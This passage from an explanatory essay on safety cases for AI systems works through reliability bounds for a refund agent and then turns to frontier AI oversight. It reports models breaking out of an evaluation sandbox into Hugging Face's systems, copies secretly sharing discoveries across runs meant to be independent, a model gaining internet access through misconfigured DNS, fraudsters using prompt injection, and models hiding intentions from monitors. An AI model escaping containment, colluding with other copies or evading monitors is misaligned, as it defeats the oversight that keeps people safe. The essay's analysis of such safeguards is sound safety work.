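The shop receives 10,000 e-mails a day, so staff would notice at most 43 wrong refunds a day. If they notice only 90% of them, there could be as many as 48. The proof shows that each costs at most 100 dollars, so the shop loses at most about 4,800 dollars a day. Without the proof, the engineers would also have to estimate the average cost of a wrong refund, which is hard when a few losses are enormous.

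The fifth step is the weakest. If wrong refunds become twice as common in January, the shop could lose 9,600 dollars a day even though the proof would still be valid. The manager could have staff check a fresh sample every week and switch the agent off if the rate rises too far. The safety case needs a separate claim about fraudsters, with a stated attack budget, because staff can learn almost nothing about them from a sample of ordinary e-mail.

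Feakins and colleagues stress that work on a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. They think AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. They point out that in aerospace, a system is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and passing tests is only one part of the case. For the shop, the equivalent decision was to put a checker between the agent and the money.

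### One tested part and one that may be perfect

The proof in this safety case limits the size of each loss, but a proof can also help show that a failure is rare. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems with two *channels*, either of which can prevent an accident. For example, a reactor might have a complex computer that shuts it down in an emergency and a much simpler backup. Engineers can test the complex channel to estimate how often it fails. The backup may be simple enough, and analysed thoroughly enough, to be "possibly perfect", meaning there is a good chance it will never fail.

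In the shop example, a failure is a refund above 100 dollars without approval. The agent requests one on about one e-mail in 1,000, so its failure probability, p_A, is 0.001. The manager believes there is a 1% chance that the checker has any fault that could let such a refund through, so its probability of imperfection, p_B, is 0.01.

If 0.01 were instead the checker's failure *rate*, multiplying the two numbers would be a mistake, because both channels might fail on the same e-mails. For example, the agent might confuse pounds with dollars, and the checker might compare amounts without looking at the currency. The rate at which both fail could then be as high as 0.001.

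Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the checker is perfect. The probability that both channels fail is

P(both fail) = P(both fail | checker perfect) × (1 − p_B) + P(both fail | checker imperfect) × p_B

The first term is zero, because a perfect checker never fails. For the second, they make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect checker fails every time. Both channels then fail whenever the agent does, which has probability p_A. Whether the checker has a fault was settled before the e-mail arrived, so it has no effect on which e-mail comes next. Therefore

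P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

This differs from a measured failure rate of one in 100,000, which would give the shop a 95% chance of at least one such refund within a month. With the checker, there is a 99% chance that such refunds never happen and a 1% chance that they happen up to ten times a day.

The bound requires, among other conditions, that each channel be able to prevent the failure alone. The checker can do this for refunds above the limit, but it can't recognize a wrong refund of 50 dollars. For wrong refunds within the limit, the shop has only one channel, so the failure rate is the agent's own rate.

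The two channels also must not share a fault. If the shop's system mistakenly marks every refund as approved, the agent will request large refunds and the checker will allow them. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, the probability c of a shared fault, and assume that both channels then always fail. The bound becomes

c + (1 − c) × p_A × p_B

If c is 0.001, this is about 0.00101, a hundred times the original figure. An engineer who wants a better bound should then examine the approval system before working further on the checker.

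The value of p_A applies to e-mails drawn at random from ordinary use. A fraudster who has found a working prompt injection can raise p_A close to 1, and the bound then rises to p_B, or 0.01. This bound is still somewhat useful because p_B is the probability that there is any fault for him to find, but if there is one, he can exploit it every day.

Finally, someone has to justify p_B. A solver's proof removes most doubts about the rules, but the rules may be mistranslated or the checker may have a bug. By the rule of three, to support a p_B of 0.01 from records alone, the shop would need records of about 300 comparable checkers that all turned out faultless. Nobody has published such records for AI agents, so for now p_B is a matter of judgment.

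### What a partial belief supports

Engineers are often reluctant to state a full prior. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and others developed from 2011 on, they need to state only one or two beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose that, from experience with similar agents, the engineers are 50% sure their agent sends a customer's address to a stranger in at most one e-mail in 10,000. They want to claim a rate of at most one in 1,000. The agent handles 3,000 test e-mails without leaking an address.

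The most pessimistic prior puts half of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other half just above one in 1,000. An agent with the lower rate would pass the test with probability 0.9999^3000, or 74%, and one with the higher rate would pass with probability 0.999^3000, or 5%. The engineers can therefore be at least

0.5 × 0.74 / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

sure of their claim. If they had started out only 10% sure, the same test would have brought them to 62%. The method doesn't free them from defending the initial belief, but they have only one number to defend.

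The initial belief can also be that a system is perfect. This makes sense for the checker but not for the agent. If the engineers believe this with probability θ and the checker passes n tests, the probability that it also passes the next m is at least the smallest value of

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − f)^(n+m)) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − f)^n)

over all possible failure rates f. With θ at 90%, the checker has at least a 97% chance of getting through another n demands without failing, and at least a 93% chance of getting through another 10n. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the earlier formula gives 50% and 9%. The worst failure rate in the first case is about 0.7/n, which is low enough to escape the test about half the time but high enough to cause trouble soon afterwards.

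Only the method's prior is pessimistic. The method still assumes that the tests are independent and realistic, that the graders are right, and that nobody changes the system.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In 2024, AI researchers began writing about safety cases for the most advanced models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

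In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to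 foresee.

Three accounts give details of the guidelines: The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The table sorts the main items by the kind of support they provide.

| What the developer should have | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| Results of alignment tests and worst-case stress tests | Measured |
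| A record of how often the model recognizes tests, with thresholds that block training | Measured |
| Attacks on the sandbox by models from the training run itself | Measured, for those attackers |
| A live monitor that catches a high share of misaligned actions | Measured |
| An automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Designed, and easy to test |
| Written arguments against the run and a list of remaining risks | Judged |
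| Approval from several senior leaders, each with a veto | Judged |

None of these items is a proof, and OpenAI can measure its monitor only against misaligned actions that it already knows about.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails.

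If a sandbox fails against 1% of escape attempts and a monitor misses 5%, nobody can simply multiply the two and claim a rate of 0.05%, because a model capable enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better at hiding its intentions from the monitor. Under Littlewood and Rushby's result, the product would be justified if one layer were possibly perfect. The best candidate is probably the rule that nothing in the training cluster can reach the internet. That rule is simple, but its implementation was not perfect. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

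People's duties can have gaps too. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a typical AI developer reconstructed from public documents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that they found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw it. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this kind of gap by making the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident.

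Mowshowitz considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but he doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would make the statistics more informative, since attempts are more common than successes and show how much the company relies on its last safeguard.

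### Where does the system end?

Austin Long, a doctoral student among the safety engineers at the University of York, doubts that their methods carry over so easily. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), he argues that applying them to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. He thinks researchers already study these problems in *agent foundations*, the study of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals.

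Safety engineers first draw a *system boundary* around everything they are responsible for. If it is too narrow, nobody deals with the risks left outside, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for risks they can't control. They also state the operating conditions, because nobody can show that a system is safe under all conditions. They then decide what counts as harm, and Long notes that definitions vary.

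The manager can settle most of this for the refund agent in an afternoon. The system consists of the model, the checker and the staff who review refunds. The operating conditions are e-mails about the shop's orders, and the harms are wrong payments, leaked data and false advice.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) asks whether the agent in that incident was the model, a single running copy, or all the copies that communicated. The copies had turned an internal software server into a message board and shared discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent. A safety case for a single run would have left the message board outside its boundary, and any failure rate calculated by treating the runs as independent would have been wrong.

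Operating conditions are no easier to define. A self-driving car may be approved only for motorways in dry weather, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A capable agent may also enter conditions that its designers excluded. Long adds that safety arguments usually concern harm from intended use, not from attacks. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to complete its task doesn't clearly belong to either category.

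An engineer can reply that these problems exist whether or not anyone writes a safety case. A company that trains the model anyway has assumed some boundary, and a written case lets others see that assumption and object to it. Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, accept that advanced AI is new but maintain that the lessons of safety engineering still apply. Another York group, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, favours a whole-system approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). This approach would at least keep people from drawing the boundary around the model alone.

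This reply is right as long as people record their doubts honestly. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case was full of errors. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Engineers call this "paper safety", and it is worse than having no safety case if people stop looking for hazards because of it.

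Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may well stop looking for evidence once the argument looks complete. OpenAI's request for written arguments against each run is a sensible precaution, especially if the people who write them don't depend on the run's success.

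### Questions that tests may answer too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks some of the most important doubts will persist until it is too late to act on them. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He argues that people still disagree about fundamental questions and have to act before anyone can settle them.

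Irving lists four skills that such an AI would need: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other agents. Testers can measure all four in today's models. But he says the outcome also depends on the AI's motivations and what people do, and no one can test how a system much more capable than its testers would behave before it exists.

Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a million failure-free runs of today's models would not be a sample of how the later models behave. A safety case could still use those runs, but only with an argument for why the results should carry over to them. According to the interview's summary, nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work.

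Irving concludes that governments and companies should pause AI development now. His 50% estimate of the danger is a judgment, like the manager's p_B, and someone who puts it at 1% can't refute him with a test. But if the manager is wrong about the checker, the shop loses some money and she can correct the mistake, whereas nobody could correct the mistake Irving fears.

OpenAI has proposed a less drastic response. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on limits and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build anything more powerful. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, something they can already partly measure. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to help define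 common benchmarks. Perplexity could indicate when a model is capable enough to require stronger evidence of safety. It wouldn't show whether that evidence is sufficient, because a model can predict text extremely well and still deceive its monitors.
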